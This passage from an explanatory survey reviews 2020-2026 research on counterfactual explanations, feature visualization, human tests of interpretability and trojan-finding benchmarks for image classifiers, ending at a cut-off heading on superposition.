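CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, doesn't start from noise at all. It learns to turn images of one class directly into images of another by a technique called flow matching. The program pairs each training image x₀ with a similar image x₁ from the other class, choosing the nearest one in the compressed codes of another network. It then picks a random point on the straight line between them,

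xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁,

and trains a network to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from xₜ, the time t and the names of both classes. If a pixel is 0.2 in the picture of a frog and 0.8 in the matching picture of a ship, the network should answer 0.6 everywhere along the line. To explain a new photograph, the program starts from its pixels and adds the predicted change in 40 small steps. With a constant prediction of 0.6, each step would raise the pixel by 0.015.

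The classifier sorts the training images into classes, and a second term in the training objective rewards steps towards images that the classifier assigns to the target class. After training, the program needs the classifier only to identify the class of the starting photograph, so it produces counterfactuals quickly.

### Switching a concept on

C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues, places a layer of named concepts partway through the diffusion model's network. This layer estimates attributes such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses the estimates to predict the noise. A user can overwrite an estimate, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1.

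The program predicts the noise with and without this change and exaggerates the difference:

guided noise = (1 + w) · (noise with the change) − w · (noise without it).

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.5 and 0.4 and w is 3, the guided value is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. The program applies this guidance only in the region marked by a classifier's gradient and pulls the rest of the image back to the original.

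Concepts are easier to discuss than gradients, but the concept layer is part of the generator. The picture therefore shows what the diffusion model has learned about smiles, which may differ from what a separate classifier has learned.

The next table compares the three methods of 2026 with some of their baselines. Values are comparable only within one test:

| Test | Method | Labels changed | Closeness to the original | Realism (lower is better) |
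|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, CelebA-HQ portraits | FiRe | 99.9% | Face similarity 0.93 | FID 1.98 |
| | MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 2.51 |
| | ACE with L1 | 95.0% | 0.89 | 3.21 |
| | DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 18.10 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | CounterFlow | 100.0% | FID from the original class 117.0 | FID from the target class 62.5 |
| | C3LT | 99.0% | 153.4 | 115.0 |
| Smiles, CelebA portraits | C-VCE | 97.9% | Average pixel change 0.0156 | Split FID 11.42 |
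| | Compressed DVCE | 99.8% | 0.0227 | 11.65 |

MaskDiME, also from 2026, builds on DiME and restricts its edits to a region. FiRe runs about three times as fast. An ordinary FID can look good merely because each edited picture resembles its original, so the split FID compares separate subsets of images.

A baseline can do badly for reasons unrelated to its design. FastDiME changed 16 percent of the labels in CounterFlow's test on CIFAR-10, but 99.0 percent in FiRe's comparison on smaller CelebA portraits.

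The scores are also a poor measure of whether a picture explains anything, since an invisible adversarial change would probably do well in all three columns. Viewers can see that the new methods change mouths rather than scattered pixels, but not whether the classifier's decision depended on all of those changes.

### Feature visualization without a generator

Generators had raised the same doubts in feature visualization, so several groups looked for priors that make an image more natural but can't add a nose or a stalk by themselves.

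MACO, introduced by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), builds on the description of an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

maximize over φ: S(image with magnitudes r and phases φ).

Shifting a wave's phase by half a cycle swaps its light and dark bands without making the wave stronger. Olah and colleagues' change of coordinates only slowed the growth of fine patterns, whereas MACO prevents them from getting any stronger. Changing the phases can still form eyes or wheels, because the positions of the waves largely determine where edges appear.

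The drawback is that MACO cannot exactly reproduce some real pictures. Close-up zebra stripes, for example, concentrate far more strength in a few waves than an average photograph does, so MACO can only approximate them.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise to show what in that photograph activates a given unit. This places it between feature visualization and counterfactual explanation. Earlier searches of this kind on standard classifiers typically made objects appear all over the picture, as in DeepDream, when the distance from the original photograph was not limited, and made no visible change when the limit was tight.

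The method maximizes

activation of the unit − λ · ‖aₗ(x) − aₗ(x₀)‖,

where x₀ is the photograph and aₗ lists the classifier's activations in an early or intermediate layer. It searches over Fourier coefficients, and at every step it averages over 16 random crops with added noise. Each crop applies equally to the photograph and the altered image, so the comparison always concerns the same part of the picture.

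Elliott and colleagues had also penalized changes in the classifier's activations, but they stopped soon after the label changed, and their altered butterfly looked the same as the original. *Feature Accentuation* keeps raising the activation, and the crops and Fourier coefficients make it hard to do so with fine noise. The effect of the penalty also depends on the layer. A penalty on pixels spreads faint patterns over the whole picture, a penalty in a late layer allows hallucinated objects, and a penalty in an intermediate layer mostly strengthens details that were already there.

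This makes it possible to produce visible counterfactuals for a standard classifier without using a generator or a robust classifier. But the search will also turn an iguana into a school bus when set to raise "school bus", even though the classifier detected nothing bus-like in the photograph. The method therefore fades in the altered image only where a separate heat map shows that the original photograph activated the unit. It scales the heat maps across many photographs, so a photograph with no trace of the feature can stay unchanged.

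The paper compares the classifier's activations for pairs of images of the same class. Activations for accentuated images correlated more strongly with those for natural photographs than the photographs' activations did with each other. The correlation with photographs was much weaker for ordinary feature visualizations. The high correlation for accentuated images is partly due to the penalty, which keeps one layer's activations close to those for a real photograph. With λ at zero, the images became more like ordinary feature visualizations. The high correlation also suggests that accentuation produces especially typical images of a class, which may hide how varied the class is.

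*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real photographs instead of a generator to guide the search. It adjusts an image so that the distribution of its activations inside the classifier matches the one the photographs produce, giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit being visualized. Details can still appear in the image merely because they are common in the chosen photographs.

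### Did the classifier or the generator make the change?

Suppose a classifier recognizes smiles only by bright teeth. Its gradient would brighten the teeth in a portrait. In the portraits used to train a diffusion model, bright teeth rarely appear without raised cheeks and narrowed eyes, so the model would tend to add those as well. The classifier would label the image "smiling", and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognizes a smile much as people do.

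The main objection to strong generators is that a realistic counterfactual may show how two classes typically differ in the generator's training images, rather than which differences the classifier relies on. If the generator adds a complete smile and the label changes, the classifier may have responded only to the bright teeth.

An experiment by Oueslati and colleagues shows how much a generator can influence the answer. They tried to add beards to portraits of women. Bearded women are very rare in the CelebA portraits. The compressed version of DVCE added facial hair, often with visible flaws, and changed the label in 74.8 percent of cases. C-VCE changed it in 1.3 percent and left most faces nearly unchanged. When used to make a woman's portrait male, C-VCE removed makeup but kept long hair, since the data set includes men with long hair.

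Oueslati and colleagues regard this as being faithful to the data, but it leaves the effect of a beard on the classifier untested. A user who saw the unchanged portraits might think that a beard has no effect, when the classifier never received a convincing picture of a woman with a beard. Unusual combinations often reveal a shortcut because they separate a cue from what usually accompanies it.

CounterFlow's experiments give a rough estimate of how much the generator contributes. Sevellec and colleagues removed the training term that rewards a change in the classifier's prediction, so the network learned only to turn images of one class into images of another. On CIFAR-10, 68.9 percent of its images still changed the predicted label as intended. The classifier still had some influence, because its predictions had been used to sort the training images into classes. But its predictions match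 the true labels on 94.8 percent of test photographs, so sorting by the true labels would have produced almost the same classes.

With the term restored, the label usually changed early on the path from the original to the finished picture. Sevellec and colleagues describe the remaining steps as making the new class plausible. Those steps may produce a better ship, but the label was already "ship" without them. An explanation that shows only the end of the path therefore includes changes that weren't needed to switch this classifier's label. FiRe's early stopping reduces this problem, but its threshold of 0.85 is also past the point where the label changes.

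### Counterfactuals without a classifier

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) make counterfactuals without using a classifier. Their program receives two groups of images, such as brain scans with and without tumors. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates detailed images from codes, and learns to split each image's code into a part common to both groups and a part specific to one of them.

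The two parts of the split must together reproduce the scan, and the tumor part should be close to zero for healthy scans. The program trains one auxiliary network to predict from the common part which group a scan came from, and another to predict the tumor part from the common part. It trains the split so that both predictions fail. To add a tumor, the program combines the common part of a healthy scan with the tumor part of another patient's scan. To remove one, it leaves out the tumor part. A last step restores fine detail.

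Only afterwards did He and Gori show the pictures to a classifier trained on real scans:

| Method | Consults the classifier | Labels changed, adding / removing tumors | FID, adding / removing | Average pixel change, adding / removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | 97.7% / 89.5% | 38.6 / 39.4 | 0.003 / 0.005 |
| DiME | Yes | 94.7% / 74.1% | 38.4 / 48.8 | 0.026 / 0.025 |
| FastDiME | Yes | 90.5% / 69.6% | 32.4 / 51.4 | 0.017 / 0.016 |
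| He and Gori | No | 95.3% / 91.4% | 27.5 / 37.5 | 0.021 / 0.022 |

The method that did not use the classifier changed the classifier's answer about as often as the methods designed to change it, and more often than any of them when removing tumors. It also produced the most realistic images. A high rate of changed labels and high realism, even together, are therefore not evidence that a counterfactual has captured anything specific to the classifier.

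He and Gori see independence from the classifier as an advantage, because its biases can't distort the pictures. That is a good reason to use the method to study tumors, but a hospital examining its classifier wants to find those biases. For example, one classifier might rely on tumors and another on a scanner mark found mostly on the tumor scans. Both the tumor and the mark distinguish the groups, so the method would tend to transfer both. The two classifiers would receive the same pictures and could both change their answers, one because of the tumor and the other because of the mark.

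The last column is more informative. ACE changed the label with about a seventh of the pixel change when adding tumors, and less than a quarter when removing them. Such small changes suggest that ACE found something this classifier is particularly sensitive to, but it might be a weakness close to an adversarial pattern rather than a medically meaningful sign.

Keeping the generator and replacing the classifier helps separate their influences on the pictures. If the pictures stay the same, they can't explain how the classifiers differ. Sevellec and colleagues trained CounterFlow against other classifiers on CIFAR-10. For a deliberately impaired copy of the original classifier, whose accuracy fell to 86.3 percent, the rate of changed labels and the average realism hardly changed. For a robust classifier, only 83.5 percent of the labels changed, but the pictures matched the target class more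 closely, with an FID of 55.7. These averages don't show whether individual photographs received different edits.

### Counterfactuals of planted shortcuts

A more direct test is to give a classifier a known shortcut and check whether the counterfactuals expose it. Delzer and Bender (2026) did this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compares methods for correcting such classifiers. For one task, they added a watermark to every portrait and made it bold in 98 percent of the smiling faces and 2 percent of the others. In a training set of 800 images, eight smiling faces had a faint watermark.

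The resulting classifier was right on 94 percent of the validation photographs, which had the same bias. On test photographs with equal numbers of every combination of smile and watermark, its accuracy was 51.3 percent overall and 7.3 percent on the worst combination.

Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual "true" if it changes the feature that defines the class, here the mouth, and "false" if it changes only something else. In one of their false counterfactuals, the person still isn't smiling, but the watermark is bolder and the classifier labels the picture "smiling". Because that label is wrong, the picture meets Freiesleben's main condition for an adversarial example, yet anyone can see that the classifier used the watermark.

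This example is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because a generator that only supplied the typical difference between the classes would probably have changed the mouth as well as the watermark.

The pictures came from the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which searches through a diffusion model trained on the same biased images. Its designers expected that adversarial examples could exist even among realistic images, so they made it follow the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. They also designed it to change one feature at a time and, when making several counterfactuals of a photograph, to steer each new one away from the features already changed.

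To correct the classifier, a teacher inspects the counterfactuals. The program adds the false ones to the training images with the original label, so a face with a bolder watermark remains "not smiling", and then retrains the classifier's last layer. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. In the versions marked "two", two of these combinations were rare in training, and in those marked "one", only one was:

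| Task and shortcut | Before correction | Corrected with counterfactuals | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (two) | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| The same (one) | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Smiling; watermark (two) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| The same (one) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| Blond hair; gender (two) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| The same (one) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% |
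| Cancer in tissue; color cast of the hospital's images (two) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| The same (one) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The follicle images had a natural bias, so Delzer and Bender used them as they were. Counterfactuals gave the best result in six of the nine cases, even though the other methods in this table received correct labels for the shortcut, which users seldom have. When Delzer and Bender tried to obtain such labels by grouping similar heat maps, they succeeded in only five of the nine cases. For blond hair, the groups often reflected background color instead of gender.

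The evidence has some weaknesses. The teacher was another classifier, trained on balanced data, so the study doesn't show how well a person would sort the pictures. Bender had helped develop both the correction method and the program that makes the counterfactuals, so this part of the study isn't an independent replication. Better accuracy shows only that enough pictures changed the shortcut while leaving the class intact. Adding such pictures would improve accuracy even if some misrepresented the classifier's reasons.

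In the version of the cancer images with one rare combination, correction left average accuracy at 75.4 percent and lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals and found nothing obviously wrong. Some seemed to alter the cells and others mainly the color, but all looked like plausible tissue. Delzer and Bender lacked the expert knowledge to tell which edits should have changed the diagnosis, and they never found the cause of the failure.

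## Tests of feature visualization, 2021 to 2026

Delzer and Bender had planted the watermark themselves, so they knew what their counterfactuals should reveal. Nobody knows in advance what most units in an ordinary classifier respond to, so it is hard to tell whether a visualization is correct. But someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to new pictures. Several groups have tested whether synthesized images enable people to make such predictions, often comparing them with the photographs that activate the unit most, which are much easier to obtain.

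### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested Olah and colleagues' method on channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either synthesized or taken from ImageNet, and the group had included the ImageNet photographs only as a baseline.

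The first experiment had ten participants. They answered correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthesized references and 92 percent with photographs, and performed close to chance without references. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many images they saw:

| References | Accuracy with synthesized images | Accuracy with photographs |
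|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The second row reports a repeat of the first experiment. Accuracy with synthesized images was ten points lower in the repeat, so it is uncertain how much more photographs help, but they helped more than synthesized images in every setup the group tried.

Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels chosen for their clear visualizations than for random ones, but the difference was not significant. Critics had suspected that published visualizations look clear because researchers pick the clearest ones. Opinions of the synthesized images varied widely, and a few participants found them exhausting to interpret. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials, they were often surprised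 that participants had found the right photograph.

The test may favor photographs because the two choices are also photographs. If the references for a channel show dogs on grass and one of the choices does too, a participant can match the scenes without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or to the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to tell people how a network handles natural images. That is a fair answer if the only goal is prediction, but it does not settle whether synthesized images are better at separating causes from correlates, as Olah and colleagues had claimed.

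### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences raised the same point, and some of the group designed a new experiment in response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so matching the scene no longer helped. Each copy had a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible.

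The experiment covered 18 units. Fifty online participants worked with each of five kinds of references:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs; a mixture of both; or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People without references did better than chance because they could guess which parts of a picture usually matter. Always choosing the copy with the main object in view scored 63 percent, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area, such as a patch of sky. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet people shown the synthesized images scored only about four points higher. Two of the researchers who had designed the task also took the test, and they scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

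Photographs no longer had an advantage over synthesized images in this experiment, which suggests that part of their earlier advantage came from matching scenes. But synthesized images had no advantage either, although knowledge of causes should have been most useful here.

The task may have kept all the scores low. A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of a picture that drives a unit, and it leaves most of a texture visible when the texture fills the whole picture. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations of the two copies differed more. It also varied greatly between units, with many near chance and a few far above it. A different way of altering the photographs might therefore reveal a difference between the kinds of references.

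### Newer methods of visualization

Both experiments used Olah and colleagues' method, so a better method might give better results. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) gave a similar covering task to 174 people. The experiment compared images from MACO, which searches only over the phases of the waves that make up an image, with images from Olah and colleagues' method and with no images. The units tested were the class outputs of two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

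Participants predicted the units better with MACO than with the older method, which was not significantly better than no visualization. The transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. The experiment didn't include photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO would do better than photographs.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, asked 58 people to rate how well an image matched a given word and how well it matched the photographs that most activate a unit, and to describe an image in their own words. VITAL's images did best in all three tasks. The researchers also used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to identify the class shown in each image. For visualizations of ResNet-50, a common network, CLIP was right about 67 percent of the time with VITAL, 13 percent with MACO and 7 percent with Olah and colleagues' method, compared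 with 69 percent for real photographs.

These results show that people and CLIP can recognize what VITAL's images depict. But real photographs of a class guide VITAL's search, so an image of a dog may be recognizable largely because of the dog photographs. The results also don't show whether the image helps someone predict the unit's responses. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study based on Fel and colleagues' procedure, and VITAL again did best. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed benchmark.

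### Larger and newer classifiers

GoogLeNet was almost ten years old by 2023, and researchers had reason to hope that later models had clearer units. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger model has room for a separate unit for each feature. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures from the web. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, of which about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

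With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. No model was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Synthesized images were again less helpful than photographs, and people's accuracy with them tended to be lower for models that were better classifiers. The visualization method may partly explain this, because researchers had refined it mainly on GoogLeNet. The group adjusted the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term for each model but couldn't revisit all the other choices.

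A robust version of ResNet-50 was an exception, because synthesized images for its units helped people significantly more than those for the standard version. This result adds to the evidence on perceptually aligned gradients, which had consisted mostly of pictures that researchers judged by eye. Photographs still helped far more than synthesized images, even for the robust network.

The most discouraging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two of the models. The two photographs in each trial had previously come from the very top and bottom of a unit's range. They were replaced with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of all photographs do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesized references. It also dropped sharply with photographs as references, and kept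 falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

The group found that activations tapered off smoothly, which suggests that the photographs that most strongly activated a unit did not form a separate cluster. Such a cluster would have made references drawn from it poor guides to the rest. People had apparently learned to recognize a unit's most extreme cases without learning how it behaves on other pictures.

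All these experiments assume that single units are worth explaining, which Szegedy and colleagues had doubted in 2013. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) avoids this assumption by using sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each feature, people predicted where in a new picture it would be active, or described what it represents. The study analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 participants about six vision transformers. Two were trained on labeled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

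The foundation models' features were consistently harder to interpret than those of same-sized models trained on labeled photographs. Performance on practical tasks did not correlate with interpretability on any benchmark the study examined. The participants didn't judge synthesized images, so these results are evidence about the models, not about feature visualization. They do suggest that switching from units to better-chosen features won't by itself make the newest models easier to understand.

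### A comparison inside the network

Experiments with people don't show whether a visualization fails because people misread it or because it misrepresents the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check that needs no participants. They reason that if a synthesized image explains how a network recognizes cats in photographs, then as it passes through the network it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do.

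They applied the check to GoogLeNet's last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is known what the unit should respond to. For each earlier layer, they compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the units from most to least active for each image and compares the two rankings. If three units have activations of 9, 4 and 1 for one image and 50, 7 and 2 for another, the correlation is 1 because the order is the same. If the order is reversed, the correlation is −1.

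Photographs of the same class don't have identical activations, and photographs of different classes have something in common, so the raw number is hard to interpret. The group therefore scaled it:

scaled similarity = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose cat photographs have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.3 with photographs of other things, and a synthesized cat has an average correlation of 0.32 with cat photographs. Its scaled similarity is then (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1. A value of 0 means that, in that layer, the synthesized cat is no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of other things are.

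The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the check supports. Photographs of cats share sofas and indoor light as well as ears and paws, and all of these raise the correlation between the photographs. An image that showed only what activates the cat unit would correlate less with the photographs because it correctly left out the sofas. The correlation also weights every unit in a layer equally, including those with little influence on the cat unit. But neither point easily explains a correlation near 0 in the middle layers. If a synthesized image contains ears that the network recognizes as ears, it should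 activate some of the same units as the photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture. They also call the check necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes it could still be untrustworthy.

An early version of their paper appeared in 2023, and Tagade and Rumbelow replied to it that year in *Prototype Generation*. They reported that their form of feature visualization produces images with natural activations throughout the network, and supported this by measuring how similar the activations were to those produced by photographs. If so, the poor result on GoogLeNet is due to one search method and not to activation maximization in general.

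### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem that holds however much the search for images improves. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1, and assume that feature visualization works perfectly. It then supplies the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. The theorem concerns how well anyone could use this information to predict f(x) for another image x.

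Someone who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule for using the four facts is guaranteed to do better, because for any rule and any function f, there is another function with the same four facts on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image. This remains true even if f is known to be a neural network trained in the usual way.

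For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, the curves y = x and y = x²⁰ both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. At x = 0.8, however, the first curve is at 0.8 and the second at about 0.01. A rule that uses only the highest and lowest points must predict the same value for both curves, so it will be wrong by at least 0.39 for one of them. With higher powers of x and points closer to x = 1, this unavoidable error gets as close to 0.5 as one likes.

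Both curves are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. Convex functions are much simpler than neural networks, but knowing that f is convex still isn't enough even to decide whether f(x) is nearer to the highest or the lowest activation. At x = 0.8, one curve is near its top and the other near its bottom.

A straight line in one dimension is predictable, since two points determine it. With more than one pixel, even weighted sums are not. The four-pixel classifier in the first section had weights of (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and a bias of −0.5. Exchange the first and third weights to get (0.5, −1, 2, 0):

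| Image | Score with the original weights | Score with the exchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), the highest | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0), the lowest | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5, so class A | −1, so class B |

Activation maximization gives the same picture for both classifiers, with the first and third pixels fully bright. The picture shows that both pixels favor class A, but not that one counts four times as much as the other. That difference in weight is why the classifiers disagree about the third image.

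Knowing a limit on how quickly f can change as the image changes does help, because images close to the peak must then also have high activations. Robust training pushes classifiers toward slower change, which may partly explain why people did better with synthesized images for the robust ResNet-50.

A developer can also alter a network so that its feature visualizations mislead while its classifications of photographs hardly change, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualizations.

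### How far the criticism reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case. It proves that for any given rule, some other function would defeat it, but it does not prove that the units of trained networks usually do. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, people were right 82 percent of the time with synthesized images, so the images must contain some usable information about real units.

Participants could do this because they assumed that a photograph resembling the reference images, in ways people notice, would also activate the unit. The theorem shows that this assumption needs a basis other than the visualization. The assumption often holds for ordinary photographs, but it fails for adversarial examples, such as a school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" although it looks nothing like any picture of an ostrich, synthesized or real.

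Researchers usually look at several different visualizations for a unit, often next to photographs. The visualizations do not reach the unit's maximum possible activation, because the constraints that make them readable also limit the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and added noise, the class score in one transformer rose from about 5 to nearly 12, and the images became less like photographs.

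The theorem's central point also applies to photographs. The nine photographs that activate a unit most give information about the top of its range and little about the rest. In Zimmermann and colleagues' harder trials, accuracy fell with both kinds of references. Photographs from the middle of the range would presumably help, and researchers could add them.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest still using feature visualization to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including real examples. They add that even this combination can fail, since other researchers have shown that the photographs that most activate a unit can also mislead. The processing check tested one method on the last layer of one network, where the right answers are known. People most want to understand units in the middle of a network, where the right answers usually aren't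 known.

### Adversarial images as a way to find faults

Feature visualization may also help find faults that nobody suspects. A classifier might wrongly treat some object as a sign of a class, and a test set won't reveal this if none of its photographs contain that object. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used adversarial examples to look for such faults. They changed the codes of an image generator to produce visible features that fooled the classifier, rather than making invisible changes to pixels.

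Such a feature suggests a hypothesis, for instance that the classifier associates a certain pattern with a certain class. The group then tested the hypothesis by pasting a photograph of the suspected feature into another photograph and checking whether the classifier's answer changed as predicted. Because this test uses only real photographs, it addresses the main objection to generators, which is that they may contribute something of their own to the image.

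In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with feature visualization on classifiers with planted flaws, which researchers call trojans. They retrained a ResNet-50 so that twelve triggers, each unrelated to the class in question, would produce a particular wrong label:

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
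|---|---|---|
| A small picture placed in the photograph | A smiley face makes the label "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A visual style applied to the whole photograph | The look of jelly beans turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that naturally appears in the photograph | A fork makes the label "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The team knew the triggers, so they could tell whether an explanation was right.

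The study tested nine methods that create or select images without using a photograph that contains the trigger. For each flaw, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. A hundred people judged each method from ten images per flaw, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods.

| Method | What the images show | Result |
|---|---|---|
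| Feature visualization with Fourier coefficients | The unit for the wrong label, or inner units that support it | Among the least helpful |
| Feature visualization with a pattern-drawing network | The same | Among the best for the label's own unit, weaker for inner units |
| TABOR, a method from security research | A reconstructed trigger | Among the least helpful |
| Adversarial patch | A patch of freely chosen pixels that fools the classifier on many photographs | In between |
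| Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions | A patch from an image generator that does the same | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Natural pictures that resemble those generated patches in the classifier's activations | Among the best |

Even with the best single method, people found the trigger only 49 percent of the time. They scored highest when shown the images from all nine methods together, though not by a significant margin. No method revealed the styles successfully.

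Adversarially made features did better than most forms of feature visualization, but one form of visualization was also among the best. It draws images with a network much like those Nguyen and colleagues used to make fooling images in 2014. The form based on Fourier coefficients, which targets the same unit, was among the worst. In this comparison, how a method drew its images mattered at least as much as whether its designers considered it visualization or attack.

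Many visualizations probably missed the triggers because they can show anything that raises a class's score, including the class itself. An image that maximizes the unit for "bullfrog" can show a bullfrog. An adversarial patch has to change the label of a photograph of something else, and its designers can also penalize any resemblance to the target class. The patch is therefore more likely to show a feature that shouldn't raise the score.

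The same study tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of a photograph. Although the photographs already contained the trigger, most methods struggled to locate it better than a simple program that marks edges.

Casper and colleagues caution that the benchmark contains only twelve flaws and that its multiple-choice format includes the right answer among the options. They also note that classifiers tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. However, a method that fails to reveal a planted trigger may still be useful for other purposes.

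### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used the same classifier. Entrants tried to beat the record of 49 percent, and 100 people again judged each featured method. Jieun Yun's team set a new record by modifying the robust feature-level adversaries. The team retrained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label but don't resemble the target class.

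The organizers had also planted four secret flaws, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants could look for them in any way they liked:

| Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| The modified robust feature-level adversaries | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs, which ranks words by how strongly they affect a class score | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD, which refines a synthesized trigger with a caption and a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
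| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs, which makes no images, converts a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, then uses the gradient to calculate how much the class score would change if the activations moved in that direction.

Both methods that found all four triggers also used an ordinary classifier without the planted flaws. TextCAVs, for example, searched for words that affected the flawed classifier more than the ordinary one. Few auditors would have this advantage, because someone investigating a classifier with a natural fault rarely has a copy without it.

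Some of the wrong answers may also have described real associations in the classifier. For the class "punching bag", the entrant who used SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves, but the planted trigger was a potted plant. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs could well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, but the contest counted only the planted trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, had a similar problem. They found that maximizing the class score tended to show the strong natural features of a class and hide subtler ones such as the planted triggers. They changed the objective to counter this, but the tendency was still visible in their images. In 2023 they had reported that their method produced natural-looking activations inside the network, but this was evidently not enough to reveal an unusual cause of a classification.

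For each of the small pictures and natural objects, at least one method from the original study or the contest helped people identify it. No method succeeded with the styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to show a style clearly, or that people may be unable to recognize such triggers even when they see them.

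## Superposition as a possible common cause, 2022 to 2026

A unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars is hard to visualize, and an adversarial change that looks like static is hard to read as an explanation. Some researchers suspect that both problems come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied small artificial networks and showed that attacks could exploit superposition in them. Later groups tested whether attacks also exploit it in image classifiers.

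### More features than dimensions

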